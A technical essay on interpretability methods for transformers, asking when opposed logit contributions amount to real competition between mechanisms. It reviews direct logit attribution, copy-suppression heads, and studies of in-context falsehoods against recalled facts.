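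The two words satisfy Kant's account as Fugate reads it, because each has its own effect when the other is absent and neither effect occurs in full when both are present. They also come fairly close to Lewin's definition, since 3 and 2 are not very different. If opposed terms in a sum are enough for conflict, then there is conflict in this filter's handling of this message, in a bank account with a salary coming in and rent going out, and in any calculation with a subtraction. Hardly anyone would call all of these conflicts, so the definition seems to overgenerate, which is the philosophical term for covering cases that a definition should exclude.

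One reply is to accept the result. "The words compete" then means only that their weights have opposite signs, which is true and harmless. This minimal sense is useful because anyone can check it with arithmetic, and we can use it to predict that removing one term will move the sum in the direction the other term pushes. A lot of research on opposed components may need only this sense.

People usually take "competition" to mean more than its thin sense, in which contributions merely have opposite signs. A reader of a paper titled *Competition of Mechanisms* will expect mechanisms that could win or lose. Someone who hears that a habit beat an instruction will expect to find, somewhere in the model, an attempt to follow the instruction. Opposite signs support neither expectation. Anyone who uses the word in the thin sense should be just as willing to say that "prize" beat "meeting" in the spam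 filter, and should mean no more by it in a transformer.

The other reply is to reserve the word "competition" for cases that meet further conditions. A room with two badly set thermostats is a better guide to those conditions than a tug-of-war, which is clearly competition but involves people who are trying to win. The conditions should not require minds. One thermostat turns a heater on below 22 degrees, and the other turns a cooler on above 20. The heater alone would keep the room at 22 or above, and the cooler alone would keep it at 20 or below.

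Between 20 and 22 degrees, both machines run. If they are equally powerful, their effects cancel, so in winter the room loses heat through its walls until it reaches about 20, and it stays there with the heater running non-stop. Without the cooler, the heater would hold the room at 22 and run only part of the time. The machines plainly work against each other, even though neither has a mind and there is no master thermostat for either to override.

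Salary and rent do not compete. A salary of $3,000 arrives in full whatever the rent is, and paying a rent of $1,000 leaves the same balance as if the salary had been $2,000 and the rent zero. Two payments from the same account can compete, however. Suppose the account holds $1,000, allows no overdraft, and has a rent payment of $1,000 and a car payment of $600 due on the same day. If the bank pays the rent first, the car payment bounces.

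Both payments lower the balance, yet one prevents the other. Opposite signs are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for competition. Attention can work the same way: the weights are all positive, but turns that contradict an instruction can still take weight away from it.

### Four conditions for rival processes

Suppose four heads contribute +3, −2, +2 and −3 to a logit difference. Pairing them in that order gives two groups, one contributing +1 and the other −1. Pairing the two positive heads and the two negative heads gives +5 and −5. Pairing +3 with −3 and +2 with −2 gives two groups that each contribute zero. The total is zero in every case, but the amount of opposition between the groups depends on how the heads are grouped.

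A claim of competition therefore needs parties that we can identify independently of how we divide the sum. The heater and the cooler qualify because they are separate machines with separate thermostats. A transformer's heads are also separate units, which helps a little, but one head may have several unrelated functions and one function may involve many heads. Better evidence would be that the heads in one group all read the same part of the prompt, or that patching can change one group's output without changing the other's. Plutarch offers similar evidence that emotion and judgement are distinct in the soul. He says that people sometimes cannot love their parents even when they judge that they should, but love a flatterer as soon as they judge that they should. Emotion follows some judgements and not others, which would be odd if the two were one thing.

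Each party must also **give its own answer alone**, as in Fugate's reading of Kant. "Alone" must mean that the rest of the model runs as usual without the rival, because one head in an otherwise empty model would produce nonsense. The recalling head in the Golden Gate example meets this condition, because "California" becomes by far the most likely answer without the suppressing head.

The suppressing head fails the stricter test because it lowers "California" without promoting another answer. When the recalling head is ablated, "Nevada" gets about 73%, but its lead over "Florida" comes entirely from the other components. The two heads do favor opposite answers to the question of whether the model will output "California". But the model outputs a token, and no token here means "anything except California". On the stricter reading, even this example, which was built to show two heads in opposition,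 does not contain two rival processes.

Behaviour alone cannot show that parts of a model meet this condition. Llama 3.1 8B almost always met each of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' constraints when given only that one, so each demand does get its own answer. But a single process that handles any constraint would give the same result as two specialised ones.

Parts of a transformer compete only if their opposition affects a difference between two logits, since the output probabilities depend on these differences. Kant restricts opposition in a similar way. As Brann points out, a ship sailing west is also not sailing south, but only an eastward push opposes its course. Two heads may write vectors that point in opposite directions in the residual stream, but this doesn't affect the answer unless it changes a logit difference, directly or through later components. For example, a component that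 draws attention weight away from an instruction indirectly lowers the instructed answer's lead, even if it writes nothing against that answer.

The spam filter still meets these three conditions if its weights are large enough for each word to decide the verdict by itself. It fails a fourth, that **one party hinders the other's working, or the clash leaves a trace or has a cost**. Plutarch's defeated desire leaves a trace, as does the tension in Lewin's strong conflicts, and the heater's clash raises the electricity bill.

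| | Separate parties | Own answer alone | Opposed in a quantity that matters | Hindrance, trace or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary and rent in a bank balance | Yes | Yes | Yes, the balance | No |
| Words in a spam filter | Yes | Yes, if the weights are large enough | Yes, the score | No |
| Teams in a tug-of-war | Yes | Yes | Yes, the position of the rope | Yes, each holds the other back and both tire |
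| Heater and cooler | Yes | Yes | Yes, the temperature | Yes, the heater runs non-stop and the room is colder |

The cases differ only in the last column, because in everyday examples the parties and the quantity are obvious from the start. In a transformer they are not obvious, and a claim of rivalry can fail at any of the four points.

Uncertainty does not count as a trace of competition. The filter's 73% comes from weights of +3 and −2, but one word with a weight of +1 would give the same result. A model that divides its probability evenly between two answers may have strong contributions on each side or hardly any on either.

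Researchers can test for hindrance by measuring what one component writes when the other is present and again when the other is ablated. If the recalling head contributes +4 in both runs, the suppressing head does not hinder it, and their outputs add. The architecture rules out some cases. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither can hinder the other while the model computes a single token, and a later component cannot hinder an earlier one. Two processes can hinder each other within one token, as neurons for rival movement plans appear to do in the brain, only if each extends over several layers, so that an early part of each can affect a later part of the other. One-way hindrance is enough to meet the condition, and it requires only that the hindering component come first.

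The four conditions apply to the claim that processes inside the model compete, not to the claim that tokens compete, which nobody disputes. Tokens compete for shares of a fixed total, as candidates in an election do even if their campaigns never affect each other. The election example therefore doesn't show that the requirement of hindrance or loss is too strict for processes inside the model.

Plato's archer meets all of these conditions. His hands are separate, each would move the bow its own way if the other let go, they have opposing effects on where the bow ends up, and both tire. They are rivals in the strong sense, although the archer has only one aim. If researchers found rival processes in a transformer, those processes could likewise serve a single purpose. For instance, training might have produced a pair in which one keeps the other from overshooting.

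## What a component's vote measures, and when a negative vote is not opposition

Checking a real model for rival processes usually begins with a table of votes like the one for the Golden Gate example. Researchers make these tables with direct logit attribution, which is the name for computing votes in the way described earlier. For two tokens $a$ and $b$, component $i$'s vote on their logit difference is

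$$v_i(a,b)=\frac{(u_a-u_b)\cdot r_i}{s}$$

Here $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the unembedding vectors, $r_i$ is the vector the component wrote and $s$ is the divisor from the final normalisation. One run of the model gives every component's vote, so the method takes little compute. The votes are easy to overinterpret, because a vote of −5 against "California" can come from several quite different things besides resistance.

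### The frozen divisor

Removing a component changes the divisor as well as the sum, but direct logit attribution keeps the old divisor. The exact alternative is to subtract the component's output $c$ from the final stream $r$, normalise what remains afresh, and see how far the logits move:

$$\text{direct effect}(c)=W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r)-W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r-c)$$

In the Golden Gate example, removing the suppressing head leaves logits of (5, 2, 1) if the divisor doesn't change. If the removal also shrinks the divisor by a tenth, the logits become about (5.56, 2.22, 1.11). The head's true effect on "California" is then −5.56, not −5, and the head also lowers "Nevada" by 0.22, although its vote there is zero. The gap between vote and effect grows with the logit that remains after the removal, so it can be large even for a component with a tiny vote.

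Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the gap between the two methods in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Over 1,000 passages, the gap averaged 49% of the size of the true effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They then fine-tuned the model to work with a constant divisor, and the gap fell to zero, as the algebra requires.

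That is a large error, but it may not carry over to larger models, because one head among a thousand probably changes the divisor less than one among 144. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) studies models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and treats the rescaling as roughly the same for all heads at a given token. If it is, the sizes of the votes are wrong but their ranking is right. The paper checks this assumption only indirectly.

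Some components work almost entirely through the divisor. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 medium contains "confidence neurons", which have large weights and push all the logits by about the same amount, so their votes on any logit difference are close to zero. Yet when Baroni and colleagues replaced the input to each of the top three with its average, the model's predictions got worse. The same replacement had no effect in the version with a constant divisor. A larger divisor shrinks every logit difference and so flattens the probabilities. A component can therefore make a model less sure of "California" without voting against it.

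### Adding the same number to every logit

The suppressing head's votes are (−5, 0, 0). Adding 5 to each gives (0, 5, 5). This changes the model's total logits from (0, 2, 1) to (5, 7, 6), but the probabilities are still 9%, 67% and 24%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. "This head votes against California" and "this head votes for every state except California" therefore describe the same head. Likewise, the recalling head's votes of (4, 0, 0) are equivalent to (0, −4, −4), which would make it the head with the negative votes.

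Real models have this freedom too, and engineers make use of it. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, wanted to store the unembedding matrix with only four bits per number. Rounding that coarse damages some versions of a matrix more than others, so they looked for an equivalent matrix that would round well. They subtracted one shared vector, call it $a$, from every token's row. Each vote then becomes

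$$\frac{(u_y-a)\cdot r_i}{s}=\frac{u_y\cdot r_i}{s}-\frac{a\cdot r_i}{s}$$

The subtracted term varies from component to component but is the same for every token, so it drops out of every logit difference. Before rounding, the altered models reproduced the original predictions almost perfectly. For Phi-4-mini, one of Microsoft's small models, the version that performed best after rounding subtracted four times the average row from each row. Single-token votes computed in that version would be different, and some might have the opposite sign, even though the model behaves identically.

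Image classifiers have the same problem. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered so that every class score rises by the same amount, which depends on the image. The classifications don't change, but methods that explain a single score give different explanations.

The 49% figure for GPT-2 small has the same weakness. Baroni and colleagues measured the error only on the logit of the correct next token. If they had used an equivalent unembedding matrix or a logit difference, the figure could have been higher or lower.

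One remedy is to centre the votes by subtracting each component's average over the vocabulary. With three tokens, (−5, 0, 0) becomes about (−3.3, 1.7, 1.7). With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the vote on "California" would become about −4.9999, and every other token would gain about 0.0001. So "votes against California" is a fair shorthand in practice, since listing 50,000 tiny votes in favour would take much longer. But it doesn't describe an extra fact about the head. Every convention preserves the differences between the head's votes, which are −5 for "California" relative to "Nevada" and 0 for "Nevada" relative to "Florida".

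Converting votes to probabilities doesn't give a better measure, because a head's effect on the probability depends on the order in which the heads are added. Everything except the two heads gives "California" a probability of 21%. Adding the recalling head raises it to 94%, and adding the suppressing head then lowers it to 9%. In the other order, the suppressing head lowers it from 21% to 0.2%, and the recalling head then raises it to only 9%. The recalling head's vote is +4 in either order. *IG-Lens* (2026), which proposes a way to divide probabilities among layers, classes direct logit attribution as additive only for logits, and only when normalisation is frozen.

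### Other ways to divide the sum

If the recalling and suppressing heads sit in the same layer, an attribution by layer merges them into a single entry of (−1, 0, 0), a mild push against "California". The opposition of 4 against 5 disappears from the attribution, though the model hasn't changed.

Finer divisions can create opposition where there seemed to be none. Because a head averages over the positions it reads, its vote splits into one term per position:

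$$\phi_{y,j}=\alpha_j\; u_y\cdot W_O v_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention weight on position $j$, $v_j$ is the vector it reads there and $W_O$ is its output matrix (the formula leaves out the divisor). The suppressing head's −5 might be the sum of −7 from the forbidden word and +2 from the words about the bridge, in which case a single head contains opposed contributions.

A term's size depends on both the head's attention weight and what the head writes. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with two heads that both read the words "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is the name "Yuki". One gives the words a weight of 0.30 and contributes nothing to the answer, while the other gives them a weight of 0.08 and contributes +1.3.

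Dividing a vote by position has practical uses. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* splits each head's vote for the model's most probable next token into the part read from the developer's instruction and the part read from the user's conflicting one. Where the user's part is larger, the method scales up the vectors at the developer's positions for that head and scales down those at the user's. On one set of simple conflicts, Llama 3.1 8B followed the developer 7% of the time before the change and 84% after. The method can work even when neither part is negative. Both instructions may raise the logit of "Je", the start of a French answer, with one raising it more, so dividing by position can reveal competition that the signs don't show. But by the later layers, the vector at a position also holds information that earlier heads brought from elsewhere, so a vote read from the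 user's words isn't always caused by them.

Researchers can also split a component's vote by learned features. They train a second network to rewrite the model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, hoping that each direction represents something recognisable. The suppressing head's vote might then split into −8 from a "forbidden" feature and +3 from a "US place name" feature. These numbers would depend on the second network as well as on the model.

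Outputs can be divided like this indefinitely. For any vector $w$, a component's output $r_i$ equals $(r_i+w)+(-w)$. If $w$ is large and points towards "California", this divides the output into two large, opposed parts. Nobody would choose this division, but it is arithmetically valid.

Dividing an attention layer into heads is easier to justify than most alternatives, because each head reads the text separately, computing its own attention weights with its own softmax. The justification is much weaker on the output side, because later components receive only the layer's total. The opposition between +4 and −5 describes how the layer arrived at −1, but no later step depends on it.

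Opposition across layers is different because the components in between read the earlier output before the later one is added. A component can therefore write a temporary message to the stream that another component later removes.

### Erasing an earlier output

The residual stream has limited room, and Elhage and colleagues speculated that some components free up space by erasing what earlier ones have written. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found what looks like an example in GELU-4L, a small four-layer research model with a 512-dimensional stream.

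They followed the output of one head in the first layer, called L0H2 because researchers count layers and heads from zero. At each later point, they measured how much of that output was still in the stream with a projection ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{b}\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is the head's output and $\mathbf{a}$ is the stream. A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. The ratio stayed near 1 through layer 1 and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed about 91% of its output in the median case.

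Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to L0H2 or just happened to write the opposite vector. They removed L0H2's output from the part of the heads' input that supplies what they write. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91, and each head's median opposed output went close to zero. So the heads read L0H2's output and write back something close to its negative.

In an attribution table, this looks like a fight. Janiak and colleagues took the model's two most probable next tokens at every position in 30 passages, and compared L0H2's vote on their logit difference with the vote of the erasing heads. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part that came from reading L0H2. The correlation was −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's vote on average. (The 91% above is a share of the vector, not of the vote on one logit difference, so the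 two figures needn't match.)

L0H2's votes had little to do with the text. Janiak and colleagues looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors lined up with the head's output, and wrote prompts that made those tokens the natural answer. One prompt, about something in a cupboard, ended with "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly ranked "bottom" first and "top" second. L0H2 had a sizeable vote for "bottom". They then patched the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and its vote hardly changed. The same patching drastically changed the votes of the heads that had the largest votes on each prompt.

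Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these predictions. I would qualify this slightly. The head's vote for "bottom" is part of the sum, but the head would add it whatever the prompt was about, and the erasing heads cancel most of it. The attribution table would show one head raising the logit for "bottom" and six lowering it, though none of them is responding to the cupboard.

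It is less certain that this is housekeeping. By Janiak and colleagues' definition, other components must read the message before the erasing heads remove it, but the experiments don't identify any component that reads it. The erasing heads might instead be correcting an unhelpful side effect of L0H2. Janiak and colleagues stress that they studied one head in one small model. They advise averaging votes over prompts with different correct answers, so that spurious votes cancel, and checking the results with patching.

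### Attribution against patching in newer models

Later work has found similar disagreements in larger models. Gema and colleagues hid one relevant statement in a long text and asked questions that required a model to understand the statement rather than copy from it. They scored each head by the votes for the right answer that it drew from the statement, minus an adjusted total for the votes it drew from elsewhere. This method identified a group of heads that matters. Disabling the 50 top-scoring heads of Qwen3-8B cut the model's score from 0.401 to zero, while disabling 50 random heads made little difference.

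Votes were much worse at identifying single heads. Gema and colleagues also patched one head at a time, from a run that included the statement into a run without it, and listed the ten heads with the largest effects. Only two of those ten were among the top ten by votes in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B.

Gema and colleagues explain how such gaps can arise. A later head may amplify or cancel what an earlier one wrote, and cancellation can give the vote the wrong sign. An MLP layer may turn an output with no vote into one that favours the answer. A learned linear correction can account for the effects of later heads but not those of MLP layers, because MLP layers are nonlinear.

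In Gemma-3-12B, the votes also picked out several heads in layer 0 that patching did not. Later components may cancel these heads' votes, as they do for L0H2, or the heads may matter only jointly with others, so that patching one alone has no effect. Gema and colleagues say they can't tell which.

Negative scores were no better a guide. In all six models, the 50 lowest-scoring heads had negative scores, and disabling them did about as little as disabling random heads. Gema and colleagues interpret these as heads that support the answer from other parts of the text. But by their algebra, a head that attends to the statement and votes against the answer also gets a negative score, so the sign alone doesn't distinguish support from suppression.

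*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) reports a simpler problem with direct logit attribution in a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. The method selected many more components than patching did, and the cut-off for selecting them was arbitrary. A lax cut-off also makes opposition easy to find, because a long list of small votes will usually include some of each sign.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

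A negative vote can also have a real and useful effect on the answer without coming from a competing component. The best-documented case is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (L10H7), which *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) examines. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

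Three kinds of evidence support this account. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that L10H7 helped most, and 80% of the sample fitted the pattern. They also found from the head's learned weights that, for 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. This evidence is unusually thorough, although they say they cannot explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

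Earlier researchers had found such heads in narrower tests, where they seemed to favour the wrong answer. In one test, the model has to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The right name has already appeared in the sentence and other heads are copying it, so L10H7 lowers its logit. The head does this to copied words in general, but here the copied word happens to be correct, so on these prompts alone the head seems to oppose the right answer. Some attribution methods don't detect these heads at all. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces a single logit back through the model, lists this as one of its limitations.

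McDougall and colleagues also found that L10H7 reduces the model's overconfidence, whereas most other heads increase it. (A model is overconfident if, for example, the answers it rates at 90% are right only 80% of the time.) Better calibration could be why training produced the head, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. But they warn that this benefit may be incidental, and that the head may exist only to restrain crude copying by earlier layers.

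L10H7's negative vote depends on the positive votes it counteracts. L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, suppressed the name less when McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main heads that copy it. This reduction accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. The two suppressing heads also compensate for each other. When L10H7 lowers a token, it leaves less for L11H10 to suppress, so L11H10 does more if L10H7 is missing. Ablating only one of them therefore understates how much it normally suppresses.

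### Is correction conflict?

A shopkeeper weighs apples in a bowl and subtracts the bowl's weight. This negative term exactly opposes part of the reading, but it isn't in conflict with the apples or the bowl. The erasing heads do something similar when they remove what L0H2 added.

L10H7 is a slightly harder case because its votes do change answers. A simpler head that always subtracted 40% of whatever the copying heads wrote would, together with them, be equivalent to copying heads at 60% strength, and no prompt could distinguish the two designs. Whether such a model had opposed heads or just weaker ones would depend on how training had built it, not on its behavior. The real L10H7 is more selective, so it suppresses copying more in some contexts than in others instead of weakening it uniformly.

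The four conditions for rival processes give a fairly clear result for both cases:

| | Separate parties | Own answer alone | Opposed in a quantity that matters | Hindrance, trace or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H2 and its erasing heads | Yes | No, on either side | Only where L0H2's output happens to favour a likely token | Perhaps, since layer 3 can no longer read most of L0H2's output |
| Copying heads and L10H7 | Yes | The copying heads only | Yes, the copied token's lead over others | Very little, since the copying heads have already written |

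Both cases fail the second condition. The copying heads would produce "love" if nothing suppressed it. Without those heads, L10H7 would have nothing to suppress, and it would not promote an answer of its own, since "war" comes from other components. L0H2 favours "bottom" regardless of the text, so its output is hardly an answer. Without L0H2, the erasing heads write almost nothing in the direction they normally remove.

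"Regulation" seems a better word than "conflict" for copy suppression, because L10H7 improves the model's predictions on average. The head may well do some harm, since it lowers a copied word's logit even when that word is right. The fourth condition covers harm because parts without goals of their own can still work against each other, as a car's brake and engine do when a driver presses both pedals. Parts with a common purpose can also be rivals, as Plato's archer showed. But each of the archer's hands would move the bow by itself, whereas copy suppression responds to what earlier layers predict.

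The ablation that tests for hindrance can therefore roughly test any negative vote, by removing the source of the positive vote and checking whether the negative one remains. For the erasing heads it nearly disappears, and for L10H7 it shrinks. The suppressing head in the Golden Gate example would keep its −5, because it reads the forbidden word in the instruction and would lower "California" even if nothing had recalled it. The test can mislead, because a component that was competing may also stop when its opponent is removed, just as a tug-of-war team stops pulling when the other side lets go. It is still more informative than the sign of the vote, which is negative in all these cases.

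## Opposed contributions measured in real models

When a model completes a familiar fact correctly, most of the large contributions increase the right answer's logit. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8b, an open research model. The paper split each attention head's contribution to the logits by the positions the head reads from, and found four sources of support for "Italy".

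On the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of associated tokens, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "is in the country of" and raise the logits of many countries at once, and MLP layers also raise many countries. Mixed heads attend to both parts of the prompt and combine the two effects. Subject heads raise tokens associated with the subject whatever the question, so they still boost "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads hardly depend on the subject, and patching the top few did not lower performance on average.

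Most of these mechanisms could not complete the facts alone, but their sum could. Some invented numbers show how this is possible:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | +2 | +3 | 0 |
| Relation head | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The subject head alone would rank "Rome" first, and the relation head alone would leave "Italy" tied with "Spain". Both heads raise the logit of "Italy", so they reinforce each other in the sense that Chughtai and colleagues use. But they have opposite effects on the logit of "Italy" minus the logit of "Rome", to which the subject head contributes −1 and the relation head +2. Whether the heads appear to compete or cooperate therefore depends on whether one measures only this difference or only the logit of "Italy".

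The choice of pair also determines which components the measurement detects. Chughtai and colleagues point to earlier research on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which measured only the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John". That difference leaves out every component that raises names in general, though the model also has to work out that a name comes next.

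### A false sentence against a remembered fact

*Competition of Mechanisms* tests what models do when a prompt contradicts a fact they have memorized. Each of its 10,000 prompts states a falsehood and then repeats the sentence without its last word, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". GPT-2 small ranked the copied word above the factual one in 96% of the prompts. Pythia-6.9B, a larger model from the same family as the Colosseum model, did so in about 70%.

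The study computes each component's contribution to the difference between the logits of "Google" and "Apple". In GPT-2 small, the first five layers contribute almost nothing. Four heads in layers 9 and 10 push the difference strongly toward the copied word, "Google". Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, account for about 70% of the total contribution in the opposite direction. These are the copy-suppressing heads that McDougall and colleagues had described. All six heads attend mainly to "Google". The two suppressing heads lower its logit by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head does. They don't promote "Apple", since their contributions to its logit are below the average for their layers.

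Ablating both heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, or from 413 prompts to 65. Multiplying by five the attention weight that each head gives to the copied word instead raised the share from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

The ablation is the better guide to what the two heads do in the intact model. They determine the answer on about 350 of the 10,000 prompts, and the model usually gives the copied answer with or without them. The fivefold increase is applied after the softmax, so the heads' attention weights no longer sum to one, as they always do in normal operation. It shows that much stronger suppression would make the model give the factual answer far more often.

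Two groups at the University of Amsterdam reran these experiments in 2025 and got the same overall pattern. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, also found a flaw in the prompts. The original set was supposed to contain only facts that are the model's first choice without the false sentence, but this was true for only 5,179 of GPT-2 small's 10,000.

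Dotsinski and colleagues rebuilt the set from prompts where GPT-2 small gets the fact right alone and answers the full prompt with one of the two words. They then repeated the fivefold boost (they call it an ablation, although it strengthens the heads). They also tried a second format, which states the falsehood and then asks a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The numbers of answers were:

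| Prompt ends with | Suppressing heads | Fact | Copied word | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Intact | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Boosted | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Intact | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Boosted | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The zeros result from how the prompts were selected. When the prompt asked a question instead of repeating the sentence, GPT-2 small stated the fact half the time, about as often as it did with the boost in the original format. So the copying is largely a response to repetition, and changing a few words in the prompt can affect the output as much as a large change inside the model.

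The last row is the best evidence that the fact wins only because the copied word's logit falls. If the two heads promoted the fact, the fact should pick up the answers that the copied word lost. The copied word lost 1,996 answers, but the fact gained only 593, and the other 1,403 went to other words.

### What the suppressing heads suppress

*Competition of Mechanisms* describes L10H7 and L11H10 as supporting the factual mechanism, which could suggest that they lower "Google" because it is false. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this against the simpler idea that the heads lower any word the model is about to copy. They replaced each falsehood with the truth, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", and boosted the same heads. If the heads target falsehoods, boosting them should not lower the correct answer.

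Boosting these heads fivefold lowered GPT-2 small's share of right answers to below 90%, and boosting them tenfold lowered it to below 70%. Pythia-6.9B's share also fell below 70% with a tenfold boost, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". In the original prompts, boosting random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small by up to tenfold mostly left the model copying as before, so the effect is specific to these heads.

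The boost hurt false copied words more than true ones, but this doesn't support the first reading, because the components that recall a true word also raise its logit, giving it a larger lead. Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general, which agrees with McDougall and colleagues' earlier finding about L10H7 on ordinary text.

They also question whether the opposing side is factual recall. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence contains the right answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". With the tenfold boost, GPT-2 small gave the fact in 71% of those prompts and 23% of the others. So in many prompts the model may be copying the "remembered" fact from the subject, and the opposition would then be between copying from two places. Pythia-6.9B, whose prompts contain this hint less often, showed a much smaller gap and seems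 to rely more on recall.

Some heads favour different answers on different kinds of question. L24H5 in Pythia-6.9B favours the copied word when the answer is a place and the fact when the answer is a language. Its average contribution over the whole data set is 0.03, so ranking heads by their averages would miss it. Whether such a head was labelled a "fact" head or a "copy" head would depend on which questions the data set contained.

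The pattern in GPT-2 small is less clear in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head in that model that clearly favours the copied word, but support for the fact was spread over many heads. Disabling that head, or boosting the two heads that most favour the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from about 15% to 22%. They can't tell whether the larger model divides the work more evenly among its heads or whether contributions to the logits are a poor way to find the heads that matter in it.

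### The same heads before and after instruction training

Most models that people use have had instruction training, a later stage that teaches a model to follow requests. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters before and after this training. In one condition, a single false sentence preceded the question, as in "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". In the other, a passage of several sentences supported the falsehood, for instance with a claim that Messi had joined a professional basketball league. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model repeated the falsehood.

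| | One sentence, before | One sentence, after | Passage, before | Passage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Instruction training made the models much less likely to repeat a falsehood stated on its own, but hardly less likely to repeat one that came with supporting detail. Pandere and colleagues gave the trained models text without the formatting that marks a user's turn, so the figures may not match the models' behavior in a chat.

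To find the heads responsible, they estimated how much a small change in each head's output would move the logit difference between the false and the true word. Unlike a vote, this estimate includes the head's effects through later components. Eight or nine of the ten highest-scoring heads were the same before and after training. Training had mainly changed how much these heads contribute.

Pandere and colleagues call this "gating", but they found a lasting difference between two versions of a model, produced by training. The word misleadingly suggests a part that opens and closes while the model runs. Their finding is not evidence for the kind of controller denied in the argument against overrides.

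Their ablations are the strongest in this line of research because they include a proper control. Ablating the five heads that most favoured the text in the prompt ("context heads") cut the rate of repeating the falsehood by 83 percentage points in the untrained Gemma, 41 in Qwen and 31 in Llama. Ablating the five heads that most favoured the remembered fact ("memory heads") raised that rate by 4 to 25 points across all six models. Ablating random sets of five heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by 3 points or less on average. In both Llama models, ablating the memory heads had no more effect than ablating the random set with the largest effect.

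So the two groups push the answer in opposite directions, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the sign of any vote. But the ablation results measure only how often the model repeated the falsehood, so when that rate falls, the model may be giving the fact or some other answer. Gemma always gave either the fact or the falsehood before instruction training, but gave neither on 48 prompts afterward.

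### Forbidding the right answer

In the experiment behind the Golden Gate example, Wang and colleagues asked a model to complete a factual sentence while forbidding it to use a particular word. Their data set has 2,634 unfinished facts, each with three words to forbid: the right answer ("California"), a related wrong one ("Florida") and an unrelated one ("floor"). Forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than 1,000-fold on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one. (An answer's odds are its probability divided by the probability of everything else.) They had kept only facts that showed a drop of at least 100-fold, so the average overstates how reliably the model follows such instructions. The larger versions of Llama 2, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, showed drops of about 18,000-fold and 6,000-fold.

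Wang and colleagues looked for the components that lower the right answer's odds when a prompt forbids it. They started from a prompt that forbids a wrong word and replaced one component's output at a time with its output from the matching prompt that forbids the right word, holding every other output fixed. They ranked the components by how far this lowered the right answer's odds, then replaced the top-ranked outputs together. Replacing the first 35 of the 1,057 components (28 heads and 7 MLP layers) lowered the odds as much as replacing all of them. The larger models needed 36 and 34 components.

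The result implies that the effects of the 1,022 components outside the 35 add up to roughly zero. The combined effect drops sharply towards the end of the ranking, which Wang and colleagues attribute to components that push the other way. Some of the 1,022 therefore suppress the answer further, while others raise it by about as much.

The method compares two prompts, so any component that contributes the same amount in both scores zero. The recalling head in the invented example, which adds 4 to "California" whatever the forbidden word is, would not appear in the ranking. The components that push the other way must therefore raise "California" more when the prompt forbids it. Copying heads could have this effect, because a prompt can't forbid a word without mentioning it. If so, the instruction causes both the suppression and part of the resistance to it.

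Wang and colleagues also found that components pasted in together have a somewhat larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The excess can only come from the normalising divisor and the logits of the other tokens. Every other output is held fixed, so no component can respond to another, and the excess doesn't show that they cooperate.

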